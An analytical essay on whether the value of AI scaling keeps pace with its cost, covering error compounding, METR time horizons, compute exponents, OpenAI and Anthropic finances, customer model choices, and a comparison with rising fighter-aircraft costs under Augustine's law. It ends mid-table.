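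Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. The researchers gave models many words at once and measured how many numbers they could add with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion) could not add more than six. R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, added over 100, Claude Sonnet 4 added 432, and GPT-5 added 2,176. If the formula holds, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude about one in 2,000. But customers pay for the extra reasoning in every answer.

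### From accuracy to compute

Sinha and colleagues suggest that continued spending on compute might be worthwhile if the length of tasks a model can complete indicates its economic value. Judging this requires knowing how task length grows with compute, as well as with accuracy. If the error rate falls as compute to the power −a, the formula implies that task length grows roughly as compute to the power a. The table starts from a model with a 1% error rate and compares two values of a.

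| Compute (units) | Steps if a = 0.15 | Extra compute per extra step | Steps if a = 1 | Extra compute per extra step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | | 69 | |
| 10 | 98 | 0.31 | 693 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 138 | 2.2 | 6,931 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 195 | 16 | 69,314 | 0.014 |

If the length of the tasks a model can finish is proportional to compute raised to the power a, then returns depend on the value of a. With a = 0.15, doubling the length takes about 100 times the compute, and after each tenfold increase in compute, an extra step takes about seven times as much compute as before. With a = 1, every extra step takes the same amount of compute. Returns per unit of compute increase only if a is greater than 1. With a = 1.2, for example, ten times the compute gives about 16 times the length.

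Compounding therefore can't turn diminishing returns into increasing ones by itself. It changes the measure of progress from accuracy, which can't exceed 100%, to task length, which has no upper limit. A curve that flattens when it shows accuracy can rise again when it shows length, but each further increase in length may still take more compute than the last. If a is below 1, benefits can grow as fast as compute only if the value of a task grows faster than its length.

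The value 0.15 is close to the exponent for reducible loss in the original Chinchilla fit. But errors in long tasks need not fall at the same rate. Loss is an average over every token, including many where several words would do equally well, while success at a task may depend on a few tokens. Developers also train models directly to complete tasks.

A model that learns to correct its mistakes can finish even longer tasks. One that fixes nine out of ten of its errors can finish tasks about ten times as long as one that is equally accurate but fixes none. If the share of errors a model fails to fix falls as compute to the power −b, length grows as compute to the power a + b, which could exceed 1 even if neither a nor b does.

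### METR's time horizons

METR tracks how the length of real software tasks that models can finish has grown, measuring length by the time people need instead of the number of steps. It introduced this method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives models the same tasks, about six runs per task, and usually scores the results automatically. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

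A two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models typically complete tasks in a fraction of the time people take. The people METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average but are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knew the code might finish much sooner.

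METR's long tasks resemble debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand copies of a model could each solve one.

Repeated attempts with an older model are a better substitute for a longer horizon when someone can check more of the work along the way. Under the step formula, a model that tries a job ten times the length of its horizon with no checks along the way succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. It needs roughly 700 full attempts for an even chance of success, so a longer horizon is close to a qualitatively new ability. But if the job has ten equal stages and a program can check each one, the model needs only two attempts per stage on average, or the work of about two full attempts, and a longer horizon saves only a modest amount of work.

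METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5 and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached about 12 hours, two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

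Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) covers an update that METR published in November. The report, based on MIT Technology Review coverage, gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier chart and says that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

### Where real tasks depart from the formula

METR's original paper attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. The compounding argument predicts that greater reliability will lengthen the tasks a model can finish. But its formula assumes that a single error ruins the job, so it may understate what better models can do when they can recover from mistakes.

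The argument's assumption that all steps are equally hard is a bigger problem. Suppose a job has 1,000 routine steps, each of which a model gets right 99.99% of the time, and one difficult step, which it gets right 20% of the time. The model would finish the job about 18% of the time. Perfecting every routine step would raise this only to 20%, so further progress depends on the difficult step. A model may fail at a long task because it lacks a particular ability, which compounding small gains in reliability would not provide.

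METR's data suggest that this happens often. GPT-5, which then had a measured horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If all these tasks were equally hard and the runs were independent, GPT-5 would have succeeded in all six runs on only about one task in 64. Success evidently depends a great deal on what a task requires, as well as on its length.

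The same problem shows up at higher success rates. Under the formula, the task length a model completes 80% of the time is about a third of the length it completes half the time. According to Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI reported that its agents finished 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. The formula would put the length they could finish 80% of the time between 35 and 70 minutes. But figures in Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, imply that OpenAI's central estimate of that length for its own work was about 12 minutes. The two figures may not describe exactly the same agents and tasks, but the gap is large.

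Naam, a technology writer, argues from OpenAI's internal data that forecasts based on METR's chart are far too optimistic. At 80% success, the horizons he extrapolates from capability scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found on its own research tasks. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which work inside a company often lacks. Extrapolation may also have exaggerated the gap, since METR did not measure all these models directly.

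Naam discusses the objection that some of the company's tasks may be impossible. This would shorten the horizons for high success rates the most. If 15% of tasks were impossible and the rest followed the formula, the 50% horizon would be about a quarter shorter, but the 80% horizon would be almost three-quarters shorter. An employee who needs dependable work still has to deal with those failures, whatever their cause.

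### Measuring the longest tasks

METR has few tasks that the best models can't do, and reliable human times for even fewer. When it expanded its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, it increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But it had timed people on only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

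The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The January changes more than halved the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed.

Uncertainty about the human times seems to affect the trend less than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertain times and failed human attempts. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a consistent error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

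Doublings of the time horizon may not represent equal progress at different task lengths either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks to estimate how much harder tasks get for AI as they take humans longer. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed most of the easy range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the chart may overstate how much they improved in those years. That can't explain all the recent rapid growth, because the horizon then rose from 1 hour to more than 5 in about nine months.

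METR's November update added much longer tasks and some that require more judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 nevertheless reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR has also come to rely on other evidence for the strongest models. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because of information from Anthropic and the model's results on one task about training a small language model faster.

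### What the trend implies about compute

METR's chart plots horizons against dates, so relating task length to compute requires the growth rates for compute given earlier. Training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, and effective compute, which also counts better methods, about thirtyfold. A horizon that doubles every 131 days grows 6.9-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of 6.9 by the logarithm of each compute growth factor gives the exponent relating task length to that measure of compute.

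| Doubling time | Growth in horizon per year | Power of training compute | Power of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 3.6-fold | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 6.9-fold | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 17-fold | 1.77 | 0.84 |

Since 2023, task length has grown faster than training compute, but some of that growth came from better methods, so the comparison alone doesn't show increasing returns to compute. The power of effective compute is a better guide to what more spending would buy at a single date, and it is below 1 in every row. By this estimate, each extra hour of task length takes more compute than the last if methods stay the same.

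These figures are rough and depend most on the estimate of how fast methods improve. If methods improved only 1.9-fold a year, as in Patel and Han's experiment, effective compute would grow about 9.5-fold a year, and the power would be 0.86 for the trend since 2023 and 1.26 for the trend since 2024. But their experiment left out reinforcement learning, which probably contributed much of the growth in time horizons. If outsiders have overestimated the growth of training compute, the true powers are higher than those in the table.

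Individual models give little sign that a single large increase in compute brings a very large jump in task length. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025 if developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning and got much larger training runs to work well. Developers did expand reinforcement learning, and several training runs were much larger than GPT-4's. The horizon's doubling time fell from about 185 days the year before to about 135, but there were no very large jumps.

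Some of the growth also came from spending more on each run. METR limits the tokens a model can use and checks that the limit is high enough, but its chart doesn't hold the cost of a task constant. Ord therefore suspects that horizons may keep rising partly because developers spend more on inference, even if the cost of each further gain is rising very fast. The gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 on the adding task shows how much a model can lengthen the tasks it finishes by reasoning for longer.

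If extra inference spending alone had raised horizons by 50% a year since 2023, the other improvements would account for a 4.6-fold annual increase instead of 6.9-fold, and horizons would grow as effective compute to the power of 0.45 instead of 0.57. The actual contribution of inference spending is uncertain, though Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that rising costs matter less for software tasks like METR's than for science questions.

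## Whether the value of new abilities keeps up with their cost

Since 2023, the length of the software tasks that the best models can finish has grown roughly as effective compute to the power 0.57. If that estimate is right, benefits can keep up with cost only if a task twice as long is worth more than twice as much. The third premise of the optimistic argument is that new abilities are worth that much.

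### The condition

If each new ability costs r times as much as the last and is worth v times as much, the benefit per dollar changes by a factor of v/r at each step. It falls if v is less than r.

In the two invented cases below, the first generation of a model costs $1 million and is worth $4 million, and each later generation costs ten times as much as the one before. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

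| Generation | Cost | Value if it rises tenfold | Value per dollar | Value if it rises fivefold | Value per dollar | Extra value per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 4 | 20 | 2 | 1.78 |
| 3 | 100 | 400 | 4 | 100 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.44 |

Suppose the first generation of an AI model costs $1 million and produces $4 million of value, and each later generation costs ten times as much as the one before. If value also rises tenfold each generation, value per dollar stays the same. If value rises only fivefold, value per dollar halves each generation. The second generation is still worth building despite these diminishing returns, because it makes a profit of $10 million, compared with $3 million for the first. The third generation breaks even, and the fourth loses $500 million.

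How long spending stays worthwhile depends on how far value exceeds cost at the start and how much more slowly value grows. If value rose ninefold with each tenfold rise in cost, value would fall below cost after 14 such rises. By then, cost would be 10¹⁴ times higher, and chips and electricity would have run out long before.

The condition also has a smooth version. If ability grows as compute to the power a, and value grows as ability to the power m, then value grows as compute to the power a × m. Returns diminish when a × m is below 1, stay level when it equals 1 and increase when it is above 1. The fivefold case corresponds to a product of about 0.70. Only the product matters, because a and m each depend on how one measures ability. Measuring ability by the square of task length, for example, would double a and halve m, leaving their product unchanged.

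If a is 0.57, m must be at least 1.75 for value to keep up with cost, so a task twice as long must be worth about 3.4 times as much. On the faster trend since 2024, where a is 0.84, it must be worth about 2.3 times as much. Ben West proposed assuming a constant hourly wage as a simplification, though he doubted it. Under that assumption, a task twice as long is worth twice as much, which is too little in both cases.

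### Profit, value to users and value to society

"Value" can mean what the developer earns, what users gain or what society gains, and one can rise while another falls. Suppose a model does a job that a customer values at $100, and running it costs the developer $5. At a price of $20, the developer makes $15 and the customer gains $80. If a competitor forces the price down to $6, the developer makes $1 and the customer gains $94. Their combined gain is $95 either way, but the developer may no longer earn enough to pay for the training run.

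Value to society also includes effects on people who are neither buyer nor seller. A published proof is useful to mathematicians who never paid for the model that found it. But if two companies buy AI to take customers from each other, each may find the purchase worthwhile while the public gains little.

The benefits of scaling could keep pace with its cost for society but not for developers. Whether developers keep scaling depends mostly on their own returns, or on the returns investors expect them to make.

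### Why value might rise steeply

The ability to do longer tasks can be worth disproportionately more because dividing up a job takes work. Suppose a job takes a person 16 hours, and each piece handed to a model takes that person half an hour to explain, check and fit into the rest. A model that can do half-hour pieces saves nothing, because the 32 handovers also take 16 hours. A model that can do one-hour pieces saves 8 hours, one that can do two-hour pieces saves 12, and one that can do the whole job saves 15.5.

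The first doubling of the task length a model can handle turns it from useless to useful, but the second adds only half as much value, and later ones add still less. So value can rise steeply as a model becomes good enough for a particular job and then level off. It keeps rising steeply only if there are longer jobs that are worth more.

Another reason is that a developer can spread the cost of one training run over many customers. OpenAI's chief financial officer writes in *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) that a single investment in research supports all the company's products. By then, OpenAI had more than a billion weekly users and 2.5 million business customers. But the number of users can't grow tenfold again in a world of about eight billion people, so further growth in revenue has to come mostly from earning more per user.

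AI that speeds up AI research could also lower the cost of developing new models. Friar reports that AI agents in OpenAI's research organization do 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labor. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's prospectus as making such self-improvement the core of its business plan. If a model helps researchers find better methods, part of its value is that the next model costs less, and sales figures don't include that benefit. Agent workdays don't measure it either, because they count how much work the agents did, not how much they sped up research.

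Ord concedes that financial returns may scale well even where quality does not. In his Forethought essay, he adds that increasing returns would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. However, the high fixed cost of training and the fear of falling behind could produce the same pattern without increasing returns.

### Why it might not

Customers may take years to use an ability that already exists. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate workers doing their tasks with a chatbot's help. They estimated that current models could save substantial time on at least half the tasks in 47% of US occupations. Yet Anthropic's data showed little use of Claude for 79% of the tasks where they predicted such savings. Apart from limits inherent to chatbots, such as being unable to do physical work, the main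 obstacles were privacy and companies' proprietary systems.

These savings are simulated, so they may be too high, and people may use other companies' models for some of the tasks. But surveys also show that adoption is far from complete. According to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), a quarter of US businesses use AI. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 16% of US employees said they used it daily.

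Slow adoption delays benefits to users, but it can eliminate a developer's profit because a model is soon surpassed. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models six months old or less. If a bank takes two years to approve an AI system, it may then buy the same ability from a cheaper competitor.

A cheaper model may already be good enough for many jobs, as the computer scientist Colin Raffel argues in the blog post *When will language models be good enough?* (2026). He retells the programmer Simon Willison's story of asking Claude Fable to fix a small fault in a user interface. The model built its own framework for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better. He also doubts that someone who wants a taco recipe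 needs a model that can solve open problems in mathematics.

Raffel's argument is strongest for tasks that models already do well. It applies less to tasks that no model can do yet, which are the ones the third premise is about. Someone who asks for taco recipes gains nothing from a model's ability to design a drug, but other people may gain a great deal from it.

### An experiment with thirteen models

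Few researchers have measured how value to users changes with training compute. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) did so in a randomized experiment with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each participant worked either without AI or with one of 13 language models. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report, analyzing the results of a statistical test and making presentation slides. Experienced professionals graded the work from 0 to 7. Merali paid $15 for acceptable work and another $15 for a grade of 5 or higher.

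Having any model raised basic earnings per minute, which depend on speed, by 81% and the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9. The differences between models were much smaller. Each year of model progress cut the time taken by about 8%, and each tenfold increase in training compute cut it by about 6%. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and the rest to better methods. The yearly trend is statistically significant, but the effect of compute is not (p ≈ 0.31), so the experiment can't rule out that compute had no effect on speed.

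Taken at face value, the compute figure implies steeply diminishing returns. Output per hour would grow as compute to the power 0.026, far below the power of 1 needed for output to grow in proportion to compute. A small gain can still be worth buying if enough people share it. Suppose 10 million professionals each earn $100,000 a year, and a tenfold larger training run makes them all 6% more productive. If the larger run costs $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the gain of about $60 billion a year repays the extra $9 billion more than six times over in the first year. The next tenfold increase also adds about $60 billion a year, but it costs an extra $90 billion.

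But the experiment was a poor test of new abilities. Merali chose tasks that people could finish in under an hour, and participants used a chatbot with few tools. AI raised total earnings by only $0.34 a minute on multi-step tasks that required outside software, compared with $1.58 on analysis and writing tasks. Merali notes that the design may understate what AI can do on the multi-step tasks. Agents that can operate the software themselves might have done much better.

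Much of the value of better models seems to have been lost when people worked with them. When the models did the analysis and writing tasks alone, their grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best averaged over 6. People working with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used, because they improved the drafts of weak models but made those of the strongest models worse. An employer would therefore have gained more from scale by letting the strongest model do the whole task than by giving it to an employee as an assistant.

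Merali estimates that continued progress could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade. The calculation multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%) by labor's share of costs (57%) and by an average productivity gain on those tasks of 175%. But a worker who becomes 175% more productive needs 64% less time for the same work, so the estimate falls to about 7% if it counts only the labor saved. The forecast also assumes that the yearly trend continues. Training compute grew about sixfold a year during the period studied, and ten more years at that rate would multiply it roughly 70-million-fold.

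### Whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) measures how often AI agents can complete whole, paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports scores on the same test of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

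The best score, meaning the share of projects that AI could complete, rose more than 16-fold in 13 months. If earlier trends held over that period, training compute for frontier models grew about sixfold and effective compute about 40-fold. In that case, the score grew faster than training compute but more slowly than effective compute.

The value to a client may have grown faster than the score. Suppose a project would cost $1,000 from a freelancer, and trying it with AI costs $150, including the time to check the result. If the AI fails, the client hires the freelancer. On average, the client loses $125 by trying AI at a success rate of 2.5% and saves $60 at 21%. At 41.3%, about twice that rate, the client saves about $263, more than four times as much.

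This is the strongest evidence for the third premise so far, because clients paid for such projects and a nearly finished one may be worth little to them. But no agent can score above 100%, so the score can rise at most another 2.4-fold. After that, value can keep growing only through larger projects or work that nobody commissions today. The score also excludes the cost of training and running each agent. And the value of freelance work may fall once AI can supply it cheaply.

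### What the developers earn

OpenAI has argued that its revenue already keeps pace with its computing power. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, reports that the company's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualized revenue (the current rate of sales projected over a full year) grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. If the growth in capacity caused the growth in revenue, revenue would scale as capacity to the power of about 1.02.

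Ord accepted the numbers but doubted that explanation. In the forum thread he and Tremlett opened, he argued that revenue depends on too many changing things, including competition and the supply of new customers, for the exponent to stay so close to 1. He thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. He did not believe ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought ten times the revenue. Another participant, Nick Laing, suspected that OpenAI had picked figures that happened to match, and he predicted the pattern would not last.

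OpenAI's revenue has since fallen behind the old pace. Another tripling would have brought it to at least $60 billion by the end of the year. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), it had instead stayed at about $50 billion for two months, and the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's own projections. Annualized figures are also less reliable than they look. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) notes that the $50 billion OpenAI reported in October was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

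OpenAI still spends far more than it earns. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that quarterly revenue grew nearly 50%, while Landymore, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, cites a higher Financial Times figure of $13.5 billion for OpenAI's quarterly loss, compared with $567 million for Anthropic. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) says the company expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027.

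OpenAI's revenue per dollar of operating cost rose from about 40 cents in the second quarter to 48 cents in the third, even though its operating loss grew. Its operating costs, calculated by adding the operating loss to revenue, rose from about $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion. One quarter is too short to show a trend, and part of the third quarter's revenue came from models that OpenAI had paid to develop earlier.

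Anthropic's figures are stronger. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) gives revenue of $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion for the first three quarters of 2026, with a first operating profit in the second quarter. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion. But Mowshowitz explains that almost all of the loss was an accounting effect, because a rising share price made the company's convertible notes more expensive on paper. By his account, Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

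Anthropic's revenue passed $11.5bn in the second quarter of 2026, up more than 14-fold from the same quarter of 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026). Its spending on compute, its largest cost, has grown about fourfold a year, so revenue grew much faster over that period. The gap between the two growth rates narrowed in the third quarter, when revenue was 1.45 times that of the second. At that pace, revenue would grow 4.4-fold in a year.

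Some of Anthropic's growth may also have come from its rivals. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp in which Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers in April. A customer who switches to a slightly better model can bring the model's developer a lot of revenue while gaining only a little. Azhar's finding about new models is open to the same doubt, since customers may move to each new model mainly because it is the current one. The new model would then earn revenue that the old one would otherwise have earned.

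Anthropic has committed to large future costs because it expects to grow rapidly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. About half, $451.6 billion, is due by the end of 2030, an average of roughly $108 billion a year. That is a third more than the company's current run-rate revenue of $81 billion. Williams concludes that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

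The companies that own the data centers are spending even more. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) puts planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, $170 billion for Microsoft, up to $205 billion for Alphabet and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is about $740 billion, compared with $410 billion in 2025. According to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026), this spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

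These sums show how much of the case for continued scaling depends on future income. They can't be compared directly with one year's AI revenue, because a data center earns money for years and some of the spending supports other services.

### What customers choose

In June, Axios reported that companies were pushing back against the cost of AI, and that one consultant's client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. In October, The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* described a similar change among programmers. If customers are content with cheaper models, the newest abilities are worth less to them than the price.

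The best public data come from OpenRouter, a service through which developers can use models from dozens of companies. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 78% of tokens in late November, up from 31% a year earlier, but nearly three-quarters of spending still went to closed models. These shares imply that customers paid roughly ten times as much per token for closed models. Developers had moved most of their usage to cheaper models but still paid a large premium for some of their work.

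In *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, Chris Selland (2026) asked whether frontier models were improving beyond what most customers will pay for, which the business scholar Clayton Christensen called "overshooting". In about six weeks of OpenRouter data, models priced below $1 per million input tokens handled about 80% of the volume, and those at $5 or more handled 3.3%. Selland considered the question hard to settle with these data. One reason is that volume is a poor guide to value. If the cheap models averaged 25 cents and the expensive ones $6, customers would be spending about the same amount on each group.

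Falling prices have also increased total spending. On OpenRouter, the average price per token fell 84% between early January and late November, while the number of paid tokens grew 52-fold, so spending rose 8.4-fold. This fits the claim in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that more work becomes worth doing as AI gets cheaper. But since early October, spending has not kept up with the growth in tokens. OpenRouter suggests customers may have begun managing costs more carefully. Its customers are mostly developers, who can switch models easily, so large companies with long contracts may behave differently.

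### Company profits and the wider economy

The gains to companies that use AI are harder to find. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, the same share as before. This suggests that the benefits have not spread to many more companies, although the models improved greatly. But this share doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a company whose gain grew from 1% of profit to 10% would count the same both times. Competition could also force companies to pass the gains on to their customers, in which case the gains would not appear in profit.

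The Stanford AI100 report, which Constantin covers, has the widest scope. Every five years, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence asks a panel of experts to assess the field. The 2026 panel, 12 members chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but concludes that new, high-quality data is running short and that compute for frontier models costs too much. It expects the next phase to rely on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. The panel also found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns.

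The lack of a visible effect on the whole economy is weak evidence about the value of the newest abilities. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue of about $131 billion is less than half a percent of a US economy of roughly $30 trillion, and some of it comes from abroad. Even if users gained twice what they paid, economists would struggle to distinguish the effect from ordinary changes in growth. Agents that can complete a large share of freelance projects are only months old. The panel warned that its report would be "out of date by the time you read it".

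## The comparison with military aircraft

Fighter aircraft seem to support the optimistic argument. Each generation of jet fighters cost much more than the last and added new abilities, such as flying faster than sound, hitting targets beyond the pilot's sight or avoiding detection by radar, and governments kept paying for them. If spending more on aircraft kept producing worthwhile new abilities for decades, spending more on AI might do the same.

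### Augustine's law

In 1979 Norman Augustine, an aerospace executive and former senior Pentagon official, published an article setting out half-joking laws about buying weapons. The best known is that the cost of a fighter quadruples every ten years. At that rate, the entire US defense budget for 2054 would buy a single aircraft. In a preface to a 2015 reprint of the article in the *Defense Acquisition Research Journal*, Augustine writes that the rise is "independent of everything else", including performance, quantity and inflation.

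Augustine thought new technology need not cost more. In *Augustine's Law*, Johnstone (2022) quotes his explanation that it "opens vast new capability vistas", and that designers then cram the new capabilities into the next aircraft. Augustine meant this as a complaint about engineers who value technology for its own sake, though a supporter of scaling could say much the same about AI budgets.

His law relates cost to date, so, like the charts of AI training costs, it can't show how much more a better product costs at any one time. It also counts inflation as cost growth and doesn't adjust for air forces buying fewer of the later models, which raises the cost of each aircraft.

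Johnstone compared the costs of 23 American fighters that entered service between 1949 and 2016. He adjusted for inflation, left out development costs, and used the cost of the hundredth aircraft built of each model. For most of the older fighters, he used Management Consulting & Research's *US Military Aircraft Cost Handbook*. Since heavier aircraft cost more to build, he then estimated what a 30,000-pound fighter would cost in each generation.

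| Generation | Average year of entry into service | Main additions | Cost (millions of 2018 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1950 | Jet engines | 12.0 |
| 2 | 1957 | Supersonic flight, radar, guided missiles | 21.2 |
| 3 | 1965 | Air defense and ground attack in one aircraft | 27.4 |
| 4 | 1977 | Better electronics and maneuverability | 50.7 |
| 4.5 | 1999 | Newer electronics, limited stealth | 80.3 |
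| 5 | 2011 | Full stealth, shared sensor data | 113.2 |

Aircraft costs grew by an average of 57% per generation, or a little over ninefold in 61 years. The cost of training frontier AI models grows 3.5-fold a year, so it rises that much in less than two years. The aircraft record therefore covers only a small part of the cost range AI developers have already crossed.

Some of the additions in the table are also more clearly new abilities than others. A third-generation fighter can handle both air defense and ground attack, but two specialized aircraft could do the same work, so that ability fails the substitution test. Guided missiles and stealth are better candidates, because pilots with only machine guns can't hit a target 20 miles away, no matter how many of them there are.

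Fighter costs have risen more slowly since 1980, by about 4% a year in nominal dollars, compared with about 15% under Augustine's law. The law implied a price of $6.24 billion in 2019, but Johnstone puts the actual price at $146 million. In his conclusion he describes the 4% as excluding inflation, but his calculation includes it. He attributes about two-thirds of that rate to inflation, which leaves real growth of about 1.3% a year.

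Augustine maintained in his 2015 preface that the forecast was still on track, citing an update in *The Economist*. *Updating Augustine's Law*, an analysis by the Washington research center CSIS, also describes continued rapid growth. It gives an average cost of $140 million for the F-35 when it entered service in 2016 and an official estimate of $300 million for a piloted sixth-generation fighter. But these figures support Johnstone. If costs had risen fourfold per decade, a fighter's cost would have gone from $140 million in 2016 to $300 million by 2022. According to Tint's *Fighter Generations Part 3* (2026), no sixth-generation fighter had entered production by April 2026.

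The slowdown shows the risk of extending trends. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on AI forecasting, suggests expecting a trend whose causes nobody understands to last about as long again as it already has. If AI's current run began in 2019, this rule gives even odds that it will last another seven years and a 22% chance that it will end within two. Augustine's cost data began in 1910, so in 1979 the rule would have given his trend even odds of lasting until 2048. The trend bent much sooner. One early ending doesn't refute a rule about odds, but it shows that even a 69-year record can be a poor guide to how long a trend will last.

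### What the extra money bought

Johnstone also compared cost with performance, using scores from a 1980 study by TASC, a Pentagon contractor. The scores combine payload, range, speed, maneuverability, navigation, survivability and the ability to find and attack targets. The F-4B, a third-generation fighter, scores 10. Scores exist only for the first four generations.

Cost rose with the performance scores, and a straight-line fit explains 85% of the variation in cost between aircraft. Johnstone takes this as evidence against Augustine's claim that cost has little to do with performance. But cost and performance both rose over time, so they would be correlated even if designers made each generation more expensive out of habit. A stronger test would compare aircraft from the same period that differ in performance.

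The averages for each generation show how much performance the money bought. Costs are again in millions of 2018 dollars.

| Generation | Cost | Performance score | Cost per point | Extra cost per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 3.9 | 3.08 | |
| 2 | 21.2 | 9.6 | 2.21 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 27.4 | 13.4 | 2.04 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 50.7 | 20.2 | 2.51 | 3.43 |

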